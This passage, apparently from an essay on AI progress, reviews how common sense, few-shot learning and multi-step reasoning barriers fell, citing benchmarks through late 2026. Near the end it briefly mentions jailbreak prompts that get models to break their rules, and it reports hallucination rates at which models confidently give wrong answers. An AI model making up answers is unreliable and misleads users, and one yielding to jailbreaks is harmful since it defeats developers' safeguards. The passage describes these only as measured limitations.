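Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a prediction that was much easier to check. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun* (January 2022), he argued that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that this knowledge may be the basis of common sense. He then described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move with the table, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never know it.

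GPT-4 could answer such questions easily about a year later. LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the rule down, but people write constantly about trays, carts, spilled drinks and things that slide off dashboards, and a model can work out the rule from these. A correct answer to his exact question is weak evidence, because the remark became famous and later models could have read about it. Models also handle variations on the question, which is stronger evidence.

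LeCun told Fridman that learning to fill in missing information was "our best shot at the moment", and he wanted machines to do it with video as well as words. He was not sceptical about neural networks, but in 2023, according to Citi Newsroom, he still said that systems trained purely on text had no understanding of the real world. His specific prediction was wrong, but current models have more trouble with visual input than with text.

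### Easy questions in late 2026

By 2026, test-writers had to work hard to find everyday questions that the best models got wrong. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with some trick questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9. By November, SimpleBench's makers had crossed out their statement that people outscored every model tested. The gap had more or less closed, though nine people are too few for a precise comparison.

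In *Humanity's First Exam*, published that month, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for failures more systematically. They wrote questions that are easy for people and kept those that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then built families of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and tested 18 models. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

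Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. But one of the tasks is to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them, which an attentive adult should rarely get wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

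The exam measures common sense only indirectly, because just 16 of its questions are about commonsense and physical reasoning. *CogGym* (2026) measures it more directly by comparing models' judgments with those of people in experiments from 100 papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning, with an average fit of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video, where 1 is a perfect match. These questions have no answer key, so a poor fit means the model judged differently from people, not necessarily that it was wrong. The fit also varied widely between experiments on the same topic.

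### Which claims failed

Statistics learned from text turned out to be able to supply common sense, and people did not have to write the knowledge down. Levesque and colleagues had claimed that such statistics would fail on a particular test, and LeCun had claimed the same about a particular question, but language models succeeded at both. The remedy was much closer to making models larger than to inventing new learning rules. GPT-3 came close to the best Winograd score with more parameters and more text, and the extra training that RoBERTa needed was a modest change. Both models used the transformer, which was new in 2017, but its inventors designed it for translation, not to provide common sense.

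It is harder to say whether scaling alone was enough for common sense in general. Marcus's bet was about a GPT-4 with "basically the same architecture but with more data". The models that do so well in 2026 were also trained on images, instruction-following and long written reasoning. This training goes beyond scaling, though it isn't the symbolic machinery Marcus recommended, so his narrower claim about scaling alone was never cleanly tested.

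His description of the models he tested was largely accurate, since GPT-3 gave a clean answer to fewer than half of his and Davis's prompts. Their complaint about reliability has held up better than their claim that GPT-3 learned only correlations between words. In 2020 they objected that nobody could tell which wording would get a right answer. Six years later, the best models still failed to answer consistently in about one in seven families of easy questions.

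## Few-shot learning as a past barrier

Learning a new task from a few examples is the closest precedent for continual learning, because both concern how a system learns and not only what it knows. In the mid-2010s, a neural network usually needed thousands of examples of each task, and a prominent group of cognitive scientists thought that changing this would require a more human-like design. In 2020, GPT-3 picked up some new tasks from a few lines of text with its weights frozen, mainly because it was large.

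### Why it seemed to need special machinery

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that people learn from little data because they build models of how the world works, whereas the neural networks of the time mostly recognised patterns. They wanted machines to have an infant's grasp of objects and people's goals, and to explain events by their causes. They also wanted "compositionality", the ability to build new concepts out of familiar parts, and "learning-to-learn", the use of earlier tasks to speed up later ones.

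The paper set two challenges, learning handwritten characters and playing the Atari game Frostbite. The standard collection for training networks on digits has 6,000 images of each digit, but a person can recognise an unfamiliar character after seeing it once, and can also draw new versions of it and break it into strokes. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. One game-playing network trained for the equivalent of 924 hours of play and scored less than 10 percent as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. An improved version reached 96 percent of the professional's score, but such networks still needed hundreds of hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play online and roughly matched the professional after 15 to 20 minutes of practice.

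A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of related experience to a new game, while the network starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point: "People never start completely from scratch". They left open whether designers would have to build in this prior knowledge or a network could learn it from related tasks.

Other researchers tried to train models specifically to learn new tasks, an approach called meta-learning. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report on the handwriting problem, cites several such methods. A matching network, for example, compares a new image with a few labelled ones, using a measure of similarity learned from many earlier small tasks. Another method, MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches for starting weights that let a model learn a new task with a few steps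 of further training. In both cases, researchers deliberately arranged the training as a long series of small learning problems.

### The GPT-3 experiment

By 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), including Amodei and Sutskever, tested whether a large enough model could do without this step. OpenAI had already tried this with GPT-2, which got only 4 percent on a test of factual questions. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the ability as "mostly absent" in that model.

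Brown and colleagues compared three conditions, and the weights stayed the same in all of them:

- Zero-shot: the model gets an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
- One-shot: it also gets one worked example.
- Few-shot: it gets as many examples as fit in its context window, usually 10 to 100.

One of their tasks was to remove stray symbols from a word. A short few-shot prompt for it could look like this:

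```
c.h!a i/r = chair
w/i n.d!o w = window
g!a.r/d e!n =
```

The model has to continue the text. To write "garden", it must infer that the equals sign links a damaged word to the repaired one, that the punctuation and spaces are noise, and that the answer is a single word in the same form as the others. The prompt states none of this. The task is also harder for a language model than it looks, because it receives text in chunks, often whole words, and has to take them apart.

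OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They had nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, and each learned from 300 billion tokens of the same mixture of text, so differences between their scores come from size and the computing power that goes with it. Comparing them is a cleaner test of scaling than anything in the dispute about common sense. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

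| Parameters | Removing symbols, few-shot | Two-digit addition, zero-shot | Two-digit addition, few-shot | Last word of a passage, zero-shot | Last word of a passage, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 42.7 | 22.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 63.6 | 57.0 |
| 13 billion | 27.3 | 15.4 | 55.5 | 72.5 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 67.2 | 76.9 | 100 | 76.2 | 86.4 |

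Larger models were better at the tasks and gained more from the examples. In the last-word test, examples halved the smallest model's score but added ten points to the largest model's, perhaps partly because small models failed to pick up the fill-in-the-blank format of the few-shot prompts. Even the largest model did worse with one example than with none, apparently because it needed several to recognise the pattern.

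Addition did not improve steadily. Few-shot accuracy had reached only 12 percent by 6.7 billion parameters, so a researcher who had seen only models up to that size could reasonably have thought addition was out of reach. Memorisation explains little of the later success. GPT-3 scored 80 percent on 2,000 three-digit addition problems, and when Brown and colleagues searched the training data for those problems, they found only 17.

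GPT-3 also clearly failed at some tasks. It could almost never reverse the letters of a word, even after 100 examples. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, even when the team tried several phrasings. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly better than an older fine-tuned model, BERT-Large, at 69, but well below the best fine-tuned system at 89.

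### How a network with fixed weights can learn

A network can learn while its weights stay the same because the weights are only part of what determines its output. As a language model reads, each token produces a pattern of activity inside the network, and the model uses the earlier patterns when it processes later tokens. The same weights produce different patterns for different text, just as the same spreadsheet formula for a trend line gives a different line for each set of numbers.

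*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) puts this formally. A prompt contains pairs *x*₁, *h*(*x*₁), *x*₂, *h*(*x*₂) and so on, followed by a new *x* for which the model has to predict *h*(*x*). The rule *h* differs from prompt to prompt. In the simplest case it is *h*(*x*) = *wx*, where *w* is a number not given to the model. If one prompt pairs 50 with 100 and 80 with 160, *w* is 2 and the answer for 70 is 140. If another pairs 50 with 150 and 80 with 240, *w* is 3 and the answer is 210. The same network can answer both, so the 2 or the 3 must be present in its temporary activity. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he saw an early version of this around the time of GPT-2, when a model given the sizes and prices of houses continued the pattern, though he called the result "not great."

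Nobody designed GPT-3 for few-shot learning. Brown and colleagues suggest that it learned this ability in pretraining, because ordinary text often contains small repeated tasks. A web page might list words with their translations, for instance, and a network that can pick up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest more accurately. If they are right, pretraining accidentally supplied the kind of small learning problems that meta-learning researchers had to construct.

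Experiments on small, purpose-built models support the idea that training has to produce this ability. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a transformer that learned a classification task from examples in its context was right 78 percent of the time. Its accuracy was at chance when the researchers shuffled the examples' labels or froze the weights that control which earlier items the network draws on. The network apparently had to learn how to compare examples, much as a matching network does.

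It is less clear how much of few-shot learning is really learning. An example might teach the model a new task or only show which familiar task to perform. Brown and colleagues thought both happened, to different degrees. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining, so a sample translation mostly shows it what to do. On Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles used to test common sense, examples raised its accuracy only from 88.3 to 88.6 percent. The symbol task looks more like new learning, since GPT-3 got only 8 percent right with an instruction alone and such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web. GPT-3 could also use invented words. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it wrote about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes."

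### From a few examples to thousands

As context windows grew, researchers could put hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that this brought substantial further gains on a range of tasks. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested prompts whose examples included images. The performance of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 10 examples to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o also improved on most of the tests, but less steadily.

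The choice of examples also matters. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, note that developers often use the same random set of examples for every question, because the model can process it once and reuse the result. They got better answers with little extra computation by adding a few examples similar to each question.

More recent studies have found limits. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) tested four small open models and found that each improved with more examples up to a point, then got worse. Beyond 900 examples, performance dropped sharply even in larger models, although a model with 14 billion parameters held up better than one with 7 billion. The study also found that three examples worked as well as further training on 5,000.

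Adding examples to a model's context can stop helping before the context window is full. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on artificial languages defined by formal rules. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, stopped improving and then got worse as the number of examples approached the study's maximum of 1,536, which took up about 77,000 of the 128,000 tokens the models could hold.

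Giving a model more examples does not always improve its performance. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) compared the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with eight examples and with 250 to 400 on two mathematics tests and a science test. With more examples, one score fell from 86.3 to 82.3 and the other two barely changed, probably because the model already knew the material. Many examples are more useful for adapting a model to an unusual task.

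Correct examples can also lower accuracy. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) showed this by altering the inputs of examples while keeping every example correct. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (November 2026) reports a more extreme case. On problems where examples were already a hindrance, replacing random examples with ones that the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed cut accuracy from 68 to 27 percent. The new examples were much longer, and they seem to have distracted the model from the question. The researchers suggest extracting the lessons from the examples and giving the model only the lessons.

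Most of these studies used models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so they are weak evidence of where the limit now lies. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from Tencent and Fudan University, gives better evidence about large models, though only those of late 2025. Experts wrote 500 bodies of new information, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented drone system, with 1,899 tasks that depend on them. A model solves less than 1 percent of the tasks without this material. With it in context, ten leading models averaged 17.2 percent, and the best, GPT-5.1, reached 23.7 percent.

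These scores understate how many requirements the models met. A task has 16.6 requirements on average, and a model gets no credit if it misses one. If misses occurred at random, a model could meet about 92 percent of the requirements and still score 23.7. Other results are harder to attribute to the marking. Scores fell as the material got longer, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1. The models did worst when they had to discover a rule from data or work within a simulated environment, averaging about 12 percent. They are better at applying a rule stated in the text than at discovering one, and new employees often have to discover rules.

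### What kind of precedent it is

Few-shot learning is stronger evidence for the optimists than common-sense reasoning is. Increasing model size was enough to produce it, using the same data and training objective, without adding causal models or a special training scheme. Longer context windows then extended it, and building them took some engineering but no new theory of learning.

Still, GPT-3's results contradicted less of what Lake and colleagues had written than it may seem. They had said that fast learning depends on rich prior knowledge, which GPT-3 got from pretraining. GPT-3 also couldn't be tested on their handwriting or Frostbite challenges in their original form, because it was a text model.

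Few-shot learning also shows how hard it can be to date the fall of a barrier. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) based its claim mostly on arithmetic, word puzzles and standard language tests. Over the next few years, models learned to use thousands of examples, but by early 2026 the best still failed most of the tasks in *CL-bench*. If continual learning develops in the same way, a weak form could arrive quickly and people could argue for years about whether it counts.

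The bigger difference is that everything GPT-3 learned from a prompt was temporary. After 100 examples it could remove the symbols from 67 percent of words, but in a new session without the examples it could do so for only 8 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares this to "long-term memory loss". Scaling has made learning within a session much stronger without making it last beyond the session.

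If Brown and colleagues are right about where few-shot learning came from, there is reason to doubt that lasting learning will appear the same way. Pretraining rewards a model for picking up a pattern early in a document because this helps it predict the rest. It doesn't similarly reward remembering something from one session to the next, since the training text doesn't contain the model's later sessions. Developers could add such a reward by training a model over many sessions and scoring it on what it retains, but that would change the training objective as well as the scale.

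## Multi-step reasoning as a past barrier

Multi-step reasoning means solving a problem in steps that build on one another, as in a proof, a plan or a long calculation. For years, language models were much worse at it than their fluent writing suggested, and making them larger helped only slowly. They improved when people got them to write out their working, and far more when developers used reinforcement learning to train them to do this well. By November 2026, a mathematician working with a language model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. No other barrier on the optimists' list has fallen so dramatically, but scaling alone contributed less to progress in multi-step reasoning than to few-shot learning.

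### Composition, planning and abstraction

The oldest of these doubts is about composition, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Someone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" will also understand "jump twice". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind because they learn associations and cannot capture this ability.

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built a miniature language called SCAN and trained networks of the time to translate its commands into actions. "Jump left", for instance, becomes a left turn followed by a jump. When the test commands were a random sample of SCAN's 20,910 commands, the best network got 99.8 percent right, so it could recombine familiar pieces. When the test required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score fell to 20.8 percent.

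The hardest test was close to Fodor's. Lake and Baroni trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The best network then got 1.2 percent of the combined "jump" commands right. After training on 32 such combinations, it got 88.4 percent of the rest right, so it could learn the pattern, but only gradually. Lake and Baroni concluded that "the fundamental component that current models are missing" was the ability to extract systematic rules from data. They suggested several remedies, including practice on many small learning problems and a separate memory for variables.

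Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made a similar complaint about planning. His group's test, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), uses problems like those in planning competitions. In one type, Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time, and a single illegal move invalidates the plan. The best language models fell "quite short". *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) put their average success rate without help at about 3 percent. In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and his colleagues argued more generally that such models "cannot, by themselves, do planning".

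François Chollet, then at Google, was concerned with abstraction. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. Under this definition, a system with enough practice could be very skilled without being very intelligent. He later wrote that language models store millions of small programs and fetch the one that fits a prompt, and that this approach "cannot adapt to novelty or pick up new skills on the fly".

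Lake and Baroni described small networks from 2017 and proposed ways to improve them. Kambhampati and Chollet made the stronger claim that language models would keep failing no matter how much text they learned from.

### Writing out the working

The first remedy was to have the model write out intermediate results, which needed no new training. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so a model that has to answer immediately can't spend longer on a harder problem. The extra tokens give it more computation, and it can use each result in the next step.

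Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed how easily this could be done. Suppose a baker makes four trays of 12 rolls and sells 30. An ordinary few-shot prompt would pair this problem with only its answer, 18. A chain-of-thought prompt would also include the working, that four times 12 is 48 and 48 minus 30 is 18. Given eight such examples, a model writes out its own working on a new problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three sizes of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

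| Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Scaling up the model without written working added 13 points, and written working slightly lowered the smallest model's score. Doing both added 52 points, enough to beat a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. So a better prompt could bring out an ability in the larger models that ordinary tests would have underestimated.

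Chain-of-thought prompting did not help with SCAN, where it scored only 16 percent. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a variant that did. The prompt first shows the model how to break a long command into shorter ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice", which becomes four smaller problems:

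1. look right
2. look around right
3. look around right thrice
4. walk twice

The model translates these in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy rose to 99.7 percent with only 14 worked translations. Lake and Baroni's networks had trained on almost 17,000 commands for the same test of longer sequences.

This refutation is weaker than the score suggests, because people wrote the examples that showed the model how to split a command. Researchers also can't repeat the "jump" test fairly with a language model, because its training data already contains the word in many combinations. But nobody had to build grammatical rules into the network. In 2023 Lake and Baroni themselves reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could match people on a similar test after practice on many small learning problems,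 which was the first remedy they had suggested in 2017.

### Training models to reason

Models trained only to imitate worked examples still made mistakes and seldom recovered from them. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. This training works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of problems on a demanding American school mathematics contest, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. Its accuracy improved both with more reinforcement learning and with longer reasoning before it answered.

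At first, it was unclear how much o1 depended on worked solutions written by people. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an experiment that used none at this stage of training. DeepSeek took an ordinary pretrained model and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format. The model's score on the same contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and it began to re-examine its own steps without being shown how.

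Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1 within weeks of its release. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, they wrote that progress since GPT-3 had been "surprisingly slow", but called o1 a "quantum improvement". The best ordinary language model had solved 62.6 percent of Blocksworld problems, and o1 solved 97.8 percent. On a disguised version with the same logic but misleading names for the actions, every ordinary model solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems, whereas o1 solved 52.8 percent. It still did badly on long problems, solving fewer than a quarter of those that needed 20 or more steps.

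These results support part of each side's case. Ordinary models improved a great deal on Blocksworld, so the 3 percent result from 2023 was not a fixed limit. But their failure on the disguised version suggests they relied heavily on familiar wording. Reinforcement learning reduced this weakness far more than the previous two years of larger models had.

### ARC-AGI as a test case

Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, gives the longest record of one reasoning test across both kinds of model. As *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. The solver then does the same to a new grid. Here is a simplified pair based on one of the public puzzles, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

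```
. G G G . .         . G G G . .
. G . G . G   -->   . G Y G . G
. G G G . .         . G G G . .
. . . G G .         . . . G G .
```

The rule is to colour yellow any black area that green encloses. It's easy to see, but other puzzles have different rules, so memorising this one is of little use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private test scored 97 and 98 percent.

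Scaling up pretraining barely affected the results. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to zero, and GPT-4o reached 5 percent in 2024. Years earlier, simple programs that tried one possible rule after another had scored up to 50 percent.

In December 2024, Chollet announced in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, had scored 75.7 percent with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens on average, roughly half the length of a novel, although most people can solve these puzzles in their heads.

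ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, now puts the cost at about $26 a puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The model costs are rough because OpenAI had not set a price for the preview. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC AGI 2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives an earlier estimate of about $200 for the cheaper setting, based on the price of a different model. The more expensive setting used 172 times as much computation but added only 12 points, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o didn't depend on it.

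OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. Practice with the format must explain some of the jump, but probably not most of it, since the test puzzles were private and had different rules.

Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, and wrote that it had fixed "the fundamental limitation" of language models. But he took the result as support for his view of scaling. He wrote that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results", and that further progress would depend on new ideas.

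ARC Prize launched a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Reasoning models did badly on it at first, as did GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had recently introduced as its largest model. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Data Phoenix, including the best commercial result that ARC Prize (2025) reported that December.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
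| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, six attempts | 75.7% | – |
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | – | 0% |
| March 2025 | o3, low setting | – | 4% (estimate) |
| December 2025 | Best commercial model | – | 37.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The late 2026 figures come from the results table on ARC Prize's website, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are within two points of GPT-6.2 on the harder test. The official human score for ARC-AGI-2 is 100 percent, but this means that at least two people solved each puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from ARC Prize's technical paper that the comparable human figure is about 53 percent. If that is right, the best models are now far ahead of an ordinary person.

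Small systems have also become good at these puzzles. ARC Prize runs a contest in which entries must work offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the contest's private ARC-AGI-2 test rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. One network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. GPT-3 has more than 2,000 times as many parameters. A system built for one kind of puzzle has an advantage, but scores like this are hard to explain if size matters most. ARC Prize has since added ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar interactive environments.

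### Apple's objection

In June 2025, when reasoning models were less than a year old, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the models' abilities were shallower than they looked. They tested the models on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 moves for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

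Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and sometimes better. Reasoning models were clearly ahead at medium difficulty, but both scored zero once the puzzles were hard enough. As the puzzles approached that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as co-author. One of the Apple puzzles involved ferrying pairs of people across a river, and Lawsen pointed out that the larger versions had no solution, so models had been marked as failing for not solving unsolvable puzzles. He also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits. When he asked instead for a short program that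 would print the moves, models produced a correct one for 15 disks.

Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors. His point about the river puzzle is sound, but his point about space doesn't explain all the failures, because a list of 1,023 moves should have fitted in the space available. Small slips could explain many of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time has only about a 36 percent chance of making 1,023 correct moves in a row. But slips can't explain why a model solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and failed a river puzzle that takes 11. The tower is a textbook exercise, so familiarity probably helped.

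The paper is good evidence that reasoning models in mid-2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures by hand. It is much weaker evidence that they could not reason, since a person would also make mistakes in a thousand moves and would sensibly write a program instead. It also couldn't show that the limits would last.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has since been a much more demanding test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project, school-level problems still challenged AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 it was solving problems meant only for top human experts. In August 2026, OpenAI released new results from an unreleased model on ten open problems. Finding them took about $2,000 worth of tokens, according to OpenAI's statement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

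On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. As Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

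MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Three days after that announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the permanent has no minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute even for large tables, but the theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial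 in the table's size.

These successes were part of a wave of AI results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during that wave, more than between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples, which might need more searching than argument, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

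It's no longer plausible that neural networks of this kind cannot reason through many steps. Formal proof also eases the problem that the Apple paper exposed, because a proof-checker catches a model's mistakes and the model can try again. A model can therefore produce 17 million correct lines without getting every line right on the first try, but it still has to find the argument.

### How big a change reinforcement learning was

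Whether this record favours the optimists depends on how one classifies reinforcement learning. One can make a good case that it is a modest tweak. Reasoning models are still transformers that produce one token at a time and start from the same pretraining. When OpenAI announced o3, Nat McAleese, then a researcher there, wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and OpenAI had already used it to make ChatGPT more helpful.

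This training also depends on scale, because it can strengthen a successful attempt only if the model sometimes succeeds. A small model that never solves a problem has no success to learn from. Similarly, writing out the working helped only the larger versions of PaLM. On this reading, pretraining supplied most of what models needed to reason, and developers found a way to bring it out.

Chollet and Kambhampati can answer that developers spent several years trying ordinary scaling on their tests, and it mostly failed. ARC Prize described reasoning systems in 2025 as a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs". Valmeekam and colleagues accepted OpenAI's description of o1 as a new kind of model, so their verdict on older models would still stand. Nobody knows what a vastly larger model would have achieved by pretraining alone, because companies changed the method before trying it.

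The sceptics' narrower claim has held up well: training a larger network to predict more text was a poor way to get it to plan or solve abstract puzzles. But "LLMs can't plan" sounds like a claim about what such networks can ever do, and in that sense it was wrong. DeepSeek's experiment is especially strong evidence against it, because an ordinary pretrained model became a strong reasoner with no change of architecture. Chollet's claim that new ideas were needed is easier to defend, though the new idea turned out to be a way of training the same kind of network, and o3 came about five years after his first puzzles.

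Reasoning is therefore a useful precedent for expecting continual learning to come from a new training method within a few years, but a poor one for expecting it from scale alone. The precedent is imperfect even for a new training method, because reinforcement learning progressed fastest on tasks where a computer could check the answers. The audience reactions and personal preferences that guided Patel's video editors are slower to collect and much harder to score than a proof.

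## How much a record of fallen barriers can prove

Common sense, few-shot learning and multi-step reasoning were all open problems for neural networks in 2018, and all three had largely been overcome by 2026. A fair estimate of whether continual learning will follow has to include both these three successes and the barriers critics named that still remain.

### A longer list

One of these is confident guessing. Marcus and Davis complained in 2020 that GPT-3 was untrustworthy, and models still often make up answers to questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

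Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 11 percent of the questions it missed, or four or five out of every 100 questions asked. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, that rate was only 4 percent for the older Gemini 4 Argon but 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent.

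A model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. Carbon answered ten percentage points more of the questions correctly than Argon, but guessed more often when it didn't know the answer. The published scores for Opus 5.5 imply that it answered about 65 percent correctly, more than Carbon, but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. Guessing has become less common in some model families, though. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that on an older set of questions, GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

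Another barrier is robustness to adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network could misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Language models are similarly vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that get them to break their own rules. Developers train models on known attacks and add filters, but have no general remedy.

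Sample efficiency, or learning a lot from little data, is harder to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on the interactive test ARC-AGI-3. The model used fewer actions than OpenAI's human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. But this is learning within a session, and developers still train models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

The last barrier on the longer list is catastrophic forgetting, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Developers mostly avoid it by freezing the weights.

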